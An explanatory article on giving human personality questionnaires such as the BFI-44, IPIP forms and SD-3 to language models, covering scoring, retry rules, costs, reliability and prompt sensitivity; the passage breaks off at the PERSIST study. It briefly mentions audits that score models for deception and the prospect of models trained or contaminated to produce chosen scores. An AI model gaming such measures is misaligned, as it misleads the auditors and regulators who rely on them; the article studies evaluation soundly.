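# Standard personality inventories as a shared measure for comparing AI models across developers

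## What a personality inventory is and how it is given to a language model

A personality inventory is a questionnaire with fixed statements, answer options and scoring rules. Psychologists wrote the well-known inventories for people. The respondent reads short descriptions such as "is talkative" or "worries a lot" and marks how well each one fits, usually from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Each description, or item, counts towards one trait, and a trait's score is the average of the respondent's scored answers to its items.

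Researchers now give the same questionnaires to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some questions concern experiences a model has never had, such as going to parties or lying awake worrying, but the model will usually pick a number from 1 to 5 when prompted. Researchers can then score its answers with the published key, as they would a student's. Some researchers think outsiders could use these questionnaires to measure every developer's models. How far the results can be trusted depends a good deal on procedural details, such as whom the prompt asks about and what the tester does when the model declines to answer.

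### The inventories and what they measure

Most inventories that researchers give to language models measure the Big Five, a set of five broad traits used to describe human personality. Extraversion covers sociability, assertiveness and energy. Agreeableness includes trust, warmth and modesty, and conscientiousness includes order and self-discipline. Neuroticism is a tendency toward anxiety, irritability and low mood. Openness covers curiosity, imagination and an interest in art.

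The Big Five Inventory, or BFI-44, measures all five traits with 44 items. The psychologist Oliver John and colleagues developed it in the early 1990s, and *Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research*, an online collection of questionnaires, includes the full form and scoring key. Each item completes the sentence "I see myself as someone who" with a phrase such as "tends to be lazy" (conscientiousness) or "has an active imagination" (openness). A successor, the BFI-2, divides the five traits into 15 narrower ones. Its official page, *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*, grants permission for personal and research use, so it is unclear whether a paid auditor could use it without asking.

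The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public-domain collection of more than 3,000 items and 250 scales that anyone may copy, edit or translate for free. Research on language models often uses two of its questionnaires. One is a 50-item form with ten items per trait. The other is the IPIP-NEO, a free counterpart to a commercial test called the NEO-PI-R, with 300 items in the full version and 120 in a shorter one. According to *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025), people's scores on the 300-item version correlate at about 0.85 with their scores on the commercial test.

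The Short Dark Triad (SD-3) measures three socially unwelcome traits outside the Big Five: Machiavellianism (cynical, calculating manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). It has 27 items, including "People see me as a natural leader" for narcissism.

| Inventory | Items | Trait scores |
|---|---|---|
| BFI-44 | 44 | Extraversion (8 items), agreeableness (9), conscientiousness (9), neuroticism (8), openness (10) |
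| IPIP 50-item form | 50 | Extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, intellect/imagination (10 each) |
| IPIP-NEO | 300 or 120 | The Big Five, plus 30 narrower facets |
| SD-3 | 27 | Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy (9 each) |

The 50-item IPIP form scores emotional stability, while the BFI-44 scores neuroticism, so a calm respondent scores high on the first and low on the second. Anyone comparing published results from the two has to reverse one of these scales first.

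In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) chose four questionnaires often used in studies of language models: the BFI-44, the SD-3, one on human values and one on moral judgement.

### Scoring four items by hand

Suppose a model answers four of the eight extraversion items in the BFI-44. For three of them, agreement indicates higher extraversion, but for the fourth, "is reserved", it indicates lower extraversion. The fourth is therefore a reverse-keyed item, and the scorer flips its answer before averaging. On a five-point scale, the flipped value is 6 minus the answer, so 5 becomes 1, 4 becomes 2, and 3 stays 3.

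| Item | Model's answer | Scored value |
|---|---|---|
| Is talkative | 4 | 4 |
| Is reserved (reverse-keyed) | 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Is full of energy | 3 | 3 |
| Is outgoing, sociable | 4 | 4 |

The trait score is (4 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 3.25, slightly above the midpoint. A scorer who forgot to flip the second answer would get 3.75.

Sixteen of the 44 BFI items are reverse-keyed. Reverse-keyed items offer some protection against a respondent who agrees with everything, because that respondent scores at the midpoint on a scale with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. But the balance varies between scales. In the 50-item IPIP form, five of the ten extraversion items are reverse-keyed, compared with eight of the ten for emotional stability and three of the ten for intellect. A model that answered 4 to every item would therefore score 3.0 on extraversion, 2.4 on emotional stability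 and 3.4 on intellect, which looks like a personality profile but comes entirely from the keying.

Some scoring rules, including IPIP's, sum the values, and others average them. The choice affects a ranking only when answers are missing. If the model in the example had declined to rate its energy, its average would barely change, from 3.25 to 3.33, but its sum would drop from 13 to 10, making it look less extraverted.

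### One administration, step by step

The tester first writes an instruction prompt that states the task, the answer options and the reply format. The tester also has to decide whom the items are about, and studies differ on this. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), Shao, Tao and colleagues told nine models from Chinese and international developers to answer as AI systems. *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits* (2024) tried its prompt with and without the line "Answer as if you were a person." In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave each of 18 models a series of short invented biographies, one of them about an animal-shelter worker who likes mushroom ravioli, and asked for answers to match. All three designs produce a score labelled "extraversion", but the score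 describes the model as an AI system in the first, a person the model invents in one version of the second, and fictional characters in the third.

Next comes the choice between one item per request and the whole form at once. Shao and colleagues sent every item as a separate request with no memory of the others, which for a 50-item form and five runs means 250 requests per model in each language. The model cannot then see its earlier answers and bring later ones into line with them. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, put the full questionnaire into a single prompt for each of 22 models. That is much quicker, but every item now sits in view of all the rest. When they asked the models to explain their choices afterwards, one recurring theme was the avoidance of contradictions between answers. (Such explanations may not reflect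 how a model really arrived at its output, as Fedorinina and colleagues themselves point out.)

Giving a model the whole form at once can also fail because the model doesn't answer every item. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) reports that a DeepSeek model given all 120 items of the shorter IPIP-NEO in one request returned about 50 answers. ChatGPT returned at most 101, and the researchers eventually split the questionnaire into six blocks of 20.

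The tester then has to turn the reply into a number. A reply of "4" can be recorded as it is, but if the model writes a paragraph about being an AI that also contains a 4, the tester needs a parsing rule to determine whether that counts as an answer. Shao and colleagues capped replies at 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which leaves little room for paragraphs. Serapio-García and colleagues ranked the answer options by the probability that the model assigned to each as the next piece of text, so they didn't need written replies. This method always produces an answer, but it works only when the tester has access to the probabilities.

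When a model replies in writing, it will leave some items without a usable answer because it refuses, calls the item inapplicable or breaks the format. This used to be very common. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) tested eight models, most of them small. On average, the models refused 54% of BFI items when they could answer freely and 31% when the items were multiple choice. Shao and colleagues tested newer models, and 13% of items across seven questionnaires still had no usable answer after retries. They tried each item up to five times, kept the first usable option and marked the item as missing only if every attempt failed. A model that refuses four times and then writes "4" therefore gets the same record as one that writes "4" straight away.

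Missing items are left out of the average. Shao and colleagues found that about a quarter of the extraversion items on the 50-item IPIP form were missing, so a typical score used seven or eight answers instead of ten. Their rule would have allowed a score based on a single answer. The reason a response is missing can also matter, and recording only that it is "missing" hides that reason. In Fedorinina and colleagues' data, the missing responses from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b were refusals on safety grounds or requests for more information, while those from DeepSeek-R1 were usually attempts at the task with garbled formatting.

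Finally, the tester repeats the procedure several times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. How much its answers vary depends partly on its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. The tester averages the item scores within each run, then averages the results across runs. If five runs give extraversion scores of 3.25, 3.25, 3.5, 3.25 and 3.0, the reported score is 3.25, and a careful tester also reports the range, 3.0 to 3.5.

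Everything the tester fixes along the way makes up the administration protocol. Three of the studies above settled it as follows.

| Choice | Shao and colleagues | Fedorinina and colleagues | Serapio-García and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per request | One | Whole questionnaire | One |
| Language | Chinese and English | Russian | English |
| Reading the answer | First usable option in the written reply | Written reply | Ranking of the options by probability |
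| Non-answers | Up to five attempts, then missing | Missing, with no substitute value | None, since one option always ranks first |
| Temperature | Default of each model's interface | Default, 0, 0.1 and 1 | No random sampling of replies |
| Repetition | Five runs per language | Three runs per temperature | 1,250 variations of the prompt |

The protocol also includes the wording of the prompt and how the tester chooses it. Fedorinina and colleagues tried several prompts and, without looking at the scores, kept the one that produced the fewest refusals and the most scorable replies. That seems a sensible rule, though another team applying it to other models might well choose a different prompt.

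Personality inventories give little guidance on how to administer them. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) states that it has no standard procedure for administering its items. It allows users to reorder, reword or translate them, or change the number of answer options, because decades of experience giving questionnaires to people suggests that such small changes hardly affect research results.

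### Reliability, predictive validity and contamination

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements give the same score. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms, then 74, then 68 for the same person within a minute has poor reliability. (A scale that has jammed at 70 has excellent reliability, which is why nobody stops at this test.)

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts behaviour outside the questionnaire. A written driving test has it if people who do well go on to have fewer accidents. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for it in language models by comparing their questionnaire answers with their behaviour in tasks, including a card game in which the player decides how much risk to take.

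Contamination is a model's exposure to a test's items or scoring rules in its training data. Han and colleagues divide it into knowledge of the items, knowledge of how they are scored, and the ability to produce a chosen score on request. Models could have been exposed to both the items and the scoring key of the BFI-44, since they appear together on an open web page.

### Who would use the scores

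The outsiders who might want such scores are, roughly, regulators, auditors and independent researchers, and they would not all make the same comparison.

A regulator would mainly want to compare developers by their models' propensities, meaning what the models tend to do rather than what they can do. It would want the same few trait scores for each company's leading model. For that, it would need one protocol that every company follows. It would also need measurement invariance, meaning that an item relates to its trait in the same way in every model.

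An auditor, an outside firm or institute that examines a particular developer's system, would more often compare a model's score with the previous release's score, or the score the developer reported with the one the auditor gets. Shao and colleagues list "longitudinal auditing", or tracking a system over time, as one possible use of their method. They ran one version of their prompt in April 2026 and a second in June, and they caution that the differences between the results may partly reflect changes in the deployed models. An auditor would therefore want to keep the prompt fixed and record the exact model version each time. The auditor would also have to decide which product to test, because the same model can be available to the public through both a bare programming interface and a chat application that stores information about its user.

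Independent researchers would want to compare many models across languages and prompts, and they would often vary the protocol to see how the results change. An average is of limited use to them because they need the answer to every item in every run, including the non-answers, to rescore the data under a different rule. Shao and colleagues have published their raw results, and Fedorinina and colleagues have released 9,642 records of models taking the tests.

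## The argument for one common inventory

The published studies are hard to use for comparing developers, partly because the research teams choose different inventories. Shao and colleagues used the 50-item IPIP form with six other questionnaires, on subjects from moral judgement to sadistic impulses. Fedorinina and colleagues used the BFI-2 and two older personality tests, the 16PF and the Eysenck Personality Inventory. Serapio-García and colleagues used the IPIP-NEO and the BFI-44. No personality inventory appears in more than one of the three studies.

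Developers also choose their own tests. Anthropic has assessed every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Petri, an open-source tool it released in October 2025. In a Petri audit, one AI model puts the model under test through simulated situations, and another scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour such as deception. If another developer runs a different test, outsiders can't directly compare the two companies' results. Each company also has an incentive to choose a test that its own models do well on.

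This is a good argument for a common measure, but it doesn't show that the measure should be a personality inventory. Anthropic could make the same argument for Petri, a tool that anyone can run on any model and that Anthropic tried on 14 leading models when releasing it.

Several researchers see a role for inventories. In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) proposed using human questionnaires as diagnostic tools for language models. They assume that models pick up something like traits from the human writing they are trained on, and that these traits may influence what the models do. Shao and colleagues suggest using their profiles to compare models as well as audit them. In *Personality Without Persons?*, the critics Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) write that people increasingly use the inventories to compare systems and to support claims about governance.

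### The five premises

Put together, these suggestions amount to an argument with five premises.

1. Any model with an interface can take the same inventory at little cost.
2. Repeating the test gives the same scores.
3. A difference in score reflects a difference between the models.
4. That difference says something about conduct that outsiders care about.
5. The score keeps its meaning once developers know that outsiders will report it.

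The conclusion is that regulators, auditors and researchers should give every developer's models the same inventory, under one administration protocol, and publish the scores side by side.

The argument depends more on stable scores than on low cost. An expensive inventory could still give sound scores, but it would lose its main advantage over tests that observe what a model does. If scores were unstable, an auditor could not check the figure a developer had reported, and a gap between two developers' scores might be only noise.

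If scores are stable but two models get different ones because they interpret the items differently, a ranking of developers based on those scores would be worthless. An auditor might still treat a sudden shift in one model's answers as a sign that its developer had changed something. If scores are unrelated to how models behave, they might interest researchers who study how models answer questionnaires, but a regulator would have no reason to collect them. If developers could train their models to get a good score, the inventory might still be useful for research on older models, but not for company reporting.

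### The Serapio-García study

The strongest evidence for the proposal comes from a study by Serapio-García and colleagues, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in December 2025. The University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind led the work, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. The detailed results are in the preprint.

The 18 models came from four developers: five PaLM models from Google, six Llama 2 models from Meta, four models from Mistral AI and three from OpenAI. Six were base models, trained only to continue text, and the other twelve were also trained to follow instructions. The newest was a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, so none is current.

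Besides the IPIP-NEO and the BFI-44, each model answered 75 items from 11 short scales on things related to personality in people, such as mood, aggression, values and creativity, for a total of 419 items. Each model answered every item under 1,250 variations of the prompt, which combined 50 biographies with five wordings of the instructions and five of the answer options, so each model gave 523,750 answers.

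They first checked whether the items for each trait hang together. The best known of their three statistics is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. If the items rise and fall together, the total varies much more than the separate items do, and alpha comes close to 1. Flan-PaLM 62B, an instruction-tuned model, averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. The base model of the same size had alphas between −0.55 and 0.67. (This is a different kind of reliability from the one in the second premise. Alpha shows that the answers agree with one another, while an auditor also needs to know whether next month's answers will agree with this month's.)

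The researchers then tested validity, meaning whether the inventory measures what it is supposed to. If it does, a character who scores high on extraversion in the IPIP-NEO should also score high on extraversion in the BFI-44, and IPIP-NEO extraversion should correlate clearly more strongly with BFI-44 extraversion than with, say, BFI-44 agreeableness. They required the matching correlations to exceed the others by at least 0.40 on average.

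| Model | Average correlation between matching traits | Average gap over other traits |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
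| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Six base models | −0.01 to 0.05 | −0.24 to 0.01 |

Five of the 18 models reached the required gap, and two more narrowly missed it. Instruction training made the biggest difference, and among instruction-tuned models the larger ones generally did better.

The 11 short scales provided another check. Agreeable people tend to score low on aggression, and extraverted people tend to report more positive moods. The larger instruction-tuned models mostly reproduced such patterns. In Flan-PaLM 540B, for example, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement and at 0.73 with valuing conformity, both of which also correlate positively with conscientiousness in people.

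These correlations are impressive, but each comes from within a single model. When GPT-4o plays a character who is extraverted on one questionnaire, the same character is usually extraverted on the other. This doesn't establish that GPT-4o is more extraverted than Llama 2-Chat, which is the kind of statement a regulator would want to make. A questionnaire can rank the characters played by each model correctly and still give scores that aren't comparable between models.

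#### Setting the traits by prompt

The researchers then tried to change the scores with prompts that told the model what sort of character to be. The prompts combined 104 adjectives, such as "talkative" and "lazy", with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". This let them set each trait at nine levels. Eleven of the twelve models they tested followed these prompts closely, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.80 between the requested level and the resulting score.

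Flan-PaLM 540B's median score moved by an average of 3.67 points, out of a possible 4, between the lowest and highest prompted trait settings. Mistral 7B Instruct's moved by only 0.78. Setting all five traits to extremes at once was harder. Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness moved only from 2.88 to 3.52 when the prompt set all five, compared with 2.37 to 4.12 when it set agreeableness alone.

A prompt can move a capable model's score on a personality inventory across most of the scale. This is useful for designing a chatbot with a particular manner, but it complicates comparisons between developers. The score describes a model together with its prompt, and a developer can put different standing instructions in each of its products.

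#### The link to generated text

The researchers had so far checked questionnaires only against other questionnaires. So they asked the largest instruction-tuned model from each family to write social media posts, up to 1.125 million in all, using the same 2,250 prompts that had set the trait levels. A program called Apply Magic Sauce, which estimates personality from writing, then rated the posts. The questionnaire scores correlated with these ratings at 0.67 on average, compared with an average of 0.38 in earlier research on people.

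This is the study's main evidence that the scores are related to behaviour. But each prompt had shaped both the questionnaire answers and the posts. A model told to be extremely anxious will give anxious answers and write anxious posts, so a high correlation partly shows that the model follows the same instruction in two formats. The people in the earlier research had no such instruction, so 0.38 is a poor benchmark. The posts are also little help in judging whether two models that score differently without a character prompt behave differently, which is what an outsider needs to know. In later studies, researchers dispute that the scores predict behaviour in other tasks.

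In the preprint, the researchers call their method an auditing tool that could help predict toxic behaviour before a model is deployed. According to St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, they also say that their public data and code could help audit advanced models before release. But in the same article Gregory Serapio-García points out that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable on a questionnaire and then behave aggressively in real tasks, even with the same prompts. He warns against "blindly trusting survey instruments" that psychologists developed for people. The study therefore supports validating an inventory on each model first, which takes much more work than sending every developer the BFI-44.

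### What a run costs

The first premise is the easiest to test because it's mostly arithmetic. Developers charge outside users by the token, and they charge more for the text the model writes (output) than for the text a user sends (input). Shao and colleagues gave each model 157 items in two languages, five times each, for a total of 1,570 requests per model. Suppose each request contains 400 input tokens, each reply uses all 32 tokens the researchers allowed, and the model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

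- Input: 1,570 × 400 = 628,000 tokens, or $1.26.
- Output: 1,570 × 32 = 50,240 tokens, or $0.50.

The total is $1.76 per model, or about $16 for all nine models in the study. Actual prices vary widely. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.10 and $0.40. At those prices, the same run would cost about $13 with Claude Opus 4.1 and 8 cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

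This estimate leaves several things out. A model that needed all five allowed attempts on every item could cost five times as much. Shao and colleagues also sent their full instructions with every item, and if those ran to 2,000 tokens instead of 400, the total would rise to about $6.80.

Reasoning could add to the cost, since many current models can write out long intermediate working before they answer, and developers usually charge for it as output. Shao and colleagues left reasoning off. If we assume 1,000 reasoning tokens per answer, the run would cost about $17.

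Validation is the largest API cost missing from this estimate. At the same assumed prices and request lengths, the 523,750 answers that Serapio-García and colleagues collected from each model would cost about $590. An auditor would have to repeat the validation for each model, because the validity results differed so much between models. Someone also has to design the protocol and analyse the answers, and that person's salary would soon exceed all of these costs.

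Tests in which an AI system carries out tasks can cost far more. Hugging Face lists costs for many of them, including GAIA, which sets assistant-style tasks that often require tools, and TAU-bench Airline, which simulates airline customer service.

| What is run, for one model | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 157 items, two languages, five runs | $1.76 | Assumed prices and lengths |
| The same with 1,000 reasoning tokens per answer | About $17 | Assumed prices and lengths |
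| The 523,750 answers of the Serapio-García study | About $590 | Assumed prices and lengths |
| TAU-bench Airline, one run | $0.31 to $180 | Documented by Hugging Face |
| GAIA, one run | $7.80 to $2,829 | Documented by Hugging Face |

The most expensive GAIA run cost about 1,600 times as much as the basic inventory run, while the cheapest TAU-bench run cost less than the inventory. The cost depends heavily on the model and the software around it. Repeating a test to measure how much the results vary multiplies the cost. One project spent about $40,000 running nine models on nine benchmarks once each, and Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* puts the cost of thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities at perhaps millions of dollars a year.

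These figures are for capability tests, so Petri, which tests propensity, is a closer comparison. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, a guide to the tool, gives a default limit of 30 auditor turns per scenario, and Anthropic's first trial used 111 scenarios. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, and both the auditor and the model under test reread the whole conversation every time, one pass through all 111 scenarios would cost roughly $240 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The real cost could be much higher, since Meridian Labs recommends using the strongest available model as the judge.

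The first premise holds, since the inventory is perhaps a hundred times cheaper than an audit of behaviour. But a regulator that can pay even one employee can afford $240 for an audit, so price alone is a weak reason for it to prefer the questionnaire. Price matters more to a student, a journalist or a volunteer project that wants to test hundreds of model versions. Hugging Face argues that academic groups, journalists and even government AI safety institutes now run out of money before they run out of technical ability when they evaluate advanced AI agents.

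The phrase "any model with an interface" also has an unstated condition. Before release, outsiders can usually test a model only if the developer gives them access, however little the test costs.

### The personality tasks in Inspect Evals

Outsiders don't need to write their own software either. Inspect Evals' *Personality* is a pair of ready-made tests in a public library that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built with partners. One is the BFI-44. The other is TRAIT, a set of 8,000 multiple-choice questions that Lee and colleagues developed from the BFI and the SD-3. A TRAIT question describes a situation, such as a day at a country fair, and asks which of four things to do. Anyone who has installed the library and has an account with a developer can run the BFI-44 with one line:

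`uv run inspect eval inspect_evals/personality_BFI --model openai/gpt-5-nano`

The user can test another company's model by changing the model name at the end of the command. TRAIT uses a similar command, but users first have to request access to the questions.

The test is easier to run than to interpret. By default, the software marks any answer in the right format "correct", so a score of 100% means only that the model replied with a valid letter every time. The trait scores come from a separate metric, `trait_ratio`. The sample BFI prompt in the documentation also omits the opening "I see myself as someone who", so the model is given only "Is talkative" and five options, with no indication of whom the statement describes. Users can add an instruction to clarify this, but two users might well add different ones.

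The documentation includes an April 2025 check of TRAIT, in which contributors ran a fifth of the questions on three models and compared the results with those of Lee and colleagues. Within each model, the eight traits ranked in the same order as in the original results, and the correlation with the original scores was at least 0.99. The contributors concluded that this smaller test reproduces both the trait profiles and the original ranking of the models.

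The profiles do match well, but the rankings are less secure. On three of the eight traits, a different model comes first.

| Trait | Source | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Lee and colleagues | 35.3% | **37.6%** | 26.7% |
| | Inspect Evals | **45.6%** | 37.4% | 25.2% |
| Agreeableness | Lee and colleagues | 85.5% | 72.1% | **86.7%** |
| | Inspect Evals | **81.4%** | 68.6% | 76.8% |
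| Neuroticism | Lee and colleagues | 24.4% | **36.4%** | 23.7% |
| | Inspect Evals | **27.8%** | 25.6% | 15.7% |

An auditor looking for the most neurotic of the three models would have picked GPT-3.5 Turbo from the original figures and GPT-4 Turbo from the new ones. The high correlations don't show this change because they compare traits within one model. All three models score high on conscientiousness and close to zero on psychopathy, so almost any two runs will produce profiles with a similar general shape. Differences between models are much smaller than differences between traits, and a shift of ten percentage points can reverse them. Lee and colleagues averaged their scores over three prompts, while the contributors used one prompt and fewer questions, and either change could have caused the shift.

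## Whether repeated tests give the same scores

Whether repeated tests give the same scores depends on what counts as repeating the test. If a tester gives a recent model the same prompts an hour later, the trait scores will usually be similar. The scores often change if the tester alters something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the items or the labels on the answer options. There is little evidence on how closely a second team's scores would match if it worked from the first team's published description, as an auditor checking a developer's figures would have to.

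### The same protocol, run again

Shao and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on what happens when the same test is repeated unchanged. They gave seven questionnaires to each of nine models five times in Chinese and five times in English, for a total of 90 complete runs. The models were two each from the Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 families, plus DeepSeek-V3.2, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and Kimi-K2.

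The researchers correlated the answers from each pair of runs, and they also calculated an intraclass correlation:

ICC = (MS_items − MS_error) / (MS_items + (k − 1) × MS_error)

Here k is the number of runs, MS_items reflects how much the answers differ between items, and MS_error reflects how much they still vary between runs. A model that gives each item the same answer in all five runs has an MS_error of 0 and an ICC of 1. Both measures were high for most models in both languages. The two GPT models were among the most consistent, and Kimi-K2 was less so.

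These measures can overstate agreement for an auditor's purposes. If a model answers three items with 2, 3 and 4 in one run and 3, 4 and 5 in the next, its trait score rises by a full point but its ICC is still 1, because this version of the statistic ignores a uniform shift. It also excludes any item the model left unanswered in even one run. A model that always rejects cruelty and always endorses fairness will have a high correlation between runs even if its answers to less clear-cut items vary.

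Shao and colleagues' comparison of whole profiles is more convincing because it detects uniform shifts. Across 20 traits, two runs of the same model were much closer together than runs of different models. The two Claude models had nearly the same profile, while the two Gemini models clearly differed, so a single score for "Google" would have hidden a real difference. Models differed significantly on 19 of the 20 traits, but this doesn't show that the differences were large. The test counted every run as a separate observation, and when repeated runs are nearly identical, even a small gap between models becomes statistically significant.

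Evidence from other teams is mixed. Fedorinina and colleagues found that scores on the BFI-2 and the 16PF hardly changed between runs or temperature settings, while scores for depression and anxiety changed the most. Their measure of change, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), reached 223.6% for one of DeepSeek-R1's scales. A small change can produce that figure, because five runs give exactly 223.6% whenever four score 0 and the fifth scores above 0, even if only slightly.

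By contrast, *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports that the models' scores varied widely across repeated measurements and were less stable than people's.

Scores can also change over time when a developer hosts the model and can update it. In *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023), a GPT model gave its most positive Big Five profile on June 9 and a more moderate one on July 10. An auditor who repeats a test only within a single afternoon won't see this kind of change.

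### Non-answers and the retry rule

Agreement between runs covers only the items a model answers, and in Shao and colleagues' study that share varied enormously.

| Model | Items with no usable answer |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.81% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 21.03% |
| Kimi-K2 | 20.26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.90% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 3% each |
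| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.94% |

Missing answers are most common on the items that a personality comparison needs. The IPIP form had the highest rate of unanswered items among the seven questionnaires, at 17.76%, and the rate for its emotional stability items reached 27.44%. The rate stayed below 3.1% on the questionnaires about dominance, moral disengagement and sadistic impulses. Every model also left more items unanswered in English than in Chinese. Kimi-K2, for example, left 34.06% unanswered in English and 6.45% in Chinese.

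All of these rates describe results after up to five attempts. The prompt told the models to reply "N/A" if an item had no stable equivalent for an AI, but the software asked again whenever they did. If a model replies "N/A" to an item 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance that it does so five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the published data would show a non-answer in only about a third of runs. For a model that replies "N/A" half the time, the figure is about 3%.

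The rule can also change the trait score. Suppose a model answers seven of the ten IPIP extraversion items at the first attempt, scoring a total of 28, and replies "N/A" to "Am the life of the party", "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" and "Am quiet around strangers". If the tester keeps asking, the model eventually gives answers scored 1, 1 and 3.

| Rule for unusable answers | Calculation | Extraversion |
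|---|---|---|
| One attempt, then leave the item out | 28 / 7 | 4.00 |
| Up to five attempts, all three items answered | 33 / 10 | 3.30 |
| Up to five attempts, only the third item answered | 31 / 8 | 3.88 |
| Fill each gap with the other models' average, here 2, 2 and 3 | 35 / 10 | 3.50 |
| Discard the whole run | None | No score |

The same model can therefore look clearly or only slightly extraverted. If it declines each of the three items 80% of the time, the five-attempt rule will also make its score vary between 3.30 and 4.00 from run to run, depending on which items get a number.

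Researchers use different rules for handling missing and invalid answers. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, filled gaps with what amounts to the average answer of the other models, so a model's score depended partly on which others were in the study. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, discarded a whole run if it contained one invalid answer. Each rule is defensible, but a regulator can't compare two developers' scores if they were calculated under different rules.

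### Changing the wording, the labels or the language

A model can get the same score every time a test is repeated but a different score when the prompt changes. In *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits*, Llama 2 scored 3.33 on extraversion at a medium temperature, with no variation over five repeats. With the study's other prompt, it scored 3.58, again with no variation.

Shao and colleagues also compared two prompts. The first began with a statement that the model was now completing the questionnaire, and the second with a request to please complete it. The request to choose one option was also worded slightly differently, but the instructions on non-answers, role-play and format were the same. The GPT models' scores changed relatively little between prompts, while other models' scores changed more, in some cases more in one language than the other. Of the questionnaires, the IPIP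 form had the largest change in non-answers.

It's hard to say what caused these changes, because the April and June runs may have used different versions of the same model. If the researchers had also rerun the April prompt in June, they could have separated the effect of the wording from that of a model update.

The effect of language was clearer because the researchers collected both versions under the same prompt in April. The models tended to score higher on extraversion and lower on agreeableness and emotional stability in Chinese than in English. The shift varied in size between models and was smallest for GPT-5.4. A regulator testing in Chinese and one testing in English could therefore publish different rankings of the same models without either making a mistake, although the translated items may also lack measurement invariance.

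People's answers also change with the wording, so a fair test needs a human baseline. For *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models and 150 people in the United States both original and reworded questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Most models' answers were about as consistent as people's. In most models, at least three-quarters of answers also stayed the same when the researchers changed "Your answer:" to "Your answer?"

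But reversing the answer options, so that the list started with "strongly agree", changed far more answers. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers on the racism questionnaire, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% on the one about sexism. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings, also tested reversed options, but found that the models' average scores correlated at 0.93 between the two orders. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Jung and colleagues counted every changed answer, while changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

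In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave the BFI and the SD-3 to 13 small open models playing five different characters. They varied the character description, task instruction, item wording and option labels (1 to 5, I to V, A to E and so on) without changing the meaning. On the BFI, a model's answers to two prompts with the same meaning typically differed by half a point to one point on the five-point scale. In most models, changing the task instruction or the labels had more effect than rewording the item. For many items, changes that kept the meaning the same explained more of the variation in answers than the choice of character did.

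That is a bad result for a test meant to tell characters apart, though it comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output). Schwager and colleagues chose these models because they needed direct access to the answer probabilities. They note that their character descriptions may also have said too little about personality, which would make the prompt's effect look larger by comparison.

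### The PERSIST study

Tosato and colleagues presented the largest of these studies at the AAAI conference in 2026. Using a method they call PERSIST, they collected more than two million responses from 25 open models to the BFI-44 and SD-3 questionnaires. They put the items in 250 random orders, wrote 100 paraphrases of each item, and switched reasoning and conversation history on and off. For most tests they set the temperature to 0, which removes nearly all randomness, so the variation came from these changes.

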